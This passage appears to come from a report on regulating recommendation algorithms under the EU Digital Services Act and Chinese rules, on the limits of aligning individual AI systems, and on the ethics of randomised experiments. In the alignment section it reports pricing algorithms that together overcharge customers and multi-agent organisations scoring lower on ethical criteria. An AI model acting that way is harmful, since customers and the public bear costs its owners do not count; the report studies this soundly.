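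Recommendation systems come under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services, including their algorithms, create systemic risks, such as risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act lists testing and adapting algorithms as possible measures, but the assessment does not require a randomised experiment. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to public data, not a feedback loop.

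China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to review their algorithms and the effects of those algorithms regularly, and to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The United States has no general federal law with similar duties.

### Whether aligning each system is enough

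Article 15(4) places a duty on each system's developer, but several systems that each behave as intended can still cause harm together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not carry over from one AI system to a group, or from a group to the society around it. Deploying a system changes the environment in which developers judged it to be aligned, and may change the values people use to judge it.

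For example, the two sellers' algorithms that settled on $30 each did what their owner wanted, which was to earn more, but customers paid $10 above the competitive price. The paper also describes cases in which AI makes a harmless action too easy. Writing comments on a proposal takes people time, which keeps the number low enough, at a few hundred, for a public body to read them. If AI systems each help one person write a comment, they may together produce more than the body can read.

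Its evidence about groups of AI agents is less direct. It cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethical criteria. According to the paper, none of the studies it cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the failures might have started in the agents themselves.

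The best objection is that these examples define alignment too narrowly, and that better alignment would fix the problem. A pricing system aligned with the public as well as its owner would count the customers' loss, and an assistant that understood its own reach would notice the flood of comments. The paper argues that predicting all the reactions to a system is impractical in an open society.

That answer is convincing for slow institutional changes but less so for the pricing example, where a regulator could measure the overcharge directly. Both sides can accept that developers should align individual systems and watch what happens after release. The paper recommends this, along with clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent.

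### Who bears the cost and who sees the data

Measuring influence can harm the people in the experiment while the benefits go mainly to others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a randomised credit model would assign interest rates by chance, which lending regulations do not currently permit. Changing what people see without asking them is also contentious. In 2014, researchers reported that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected their emotions. The measured effects were tiny, but the study was widely criticised because users had not specifically consented. By contrast, the 85 participants in the search experiment described earlier had volunteered.

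Developers can often bear the cost themselves. If regulators allowed it, a bank could give a random group of risky applicants a lower rate than its model recommends. Cutting the rate by 2 percentage points on 500 loans of $10,000 would cost about $100,000 a year in interest. Any reduction in defaults would offset some of that, and no applicant would pay more. The bank would learn how lower rates affect defaults, but not how higher rates do.

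Outside researchers rarely have these options, because the platform controls both the algorithm and the records. Audits with automated accounts leave out people's responses, and browser extensions collect data only from volunteers. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. That right covers data a platform already has. If the platform never varied its recommendations at random, or did not store what it showed each person, even researchers with full access to its records could, like the bank, find several explanations that fit equally well.
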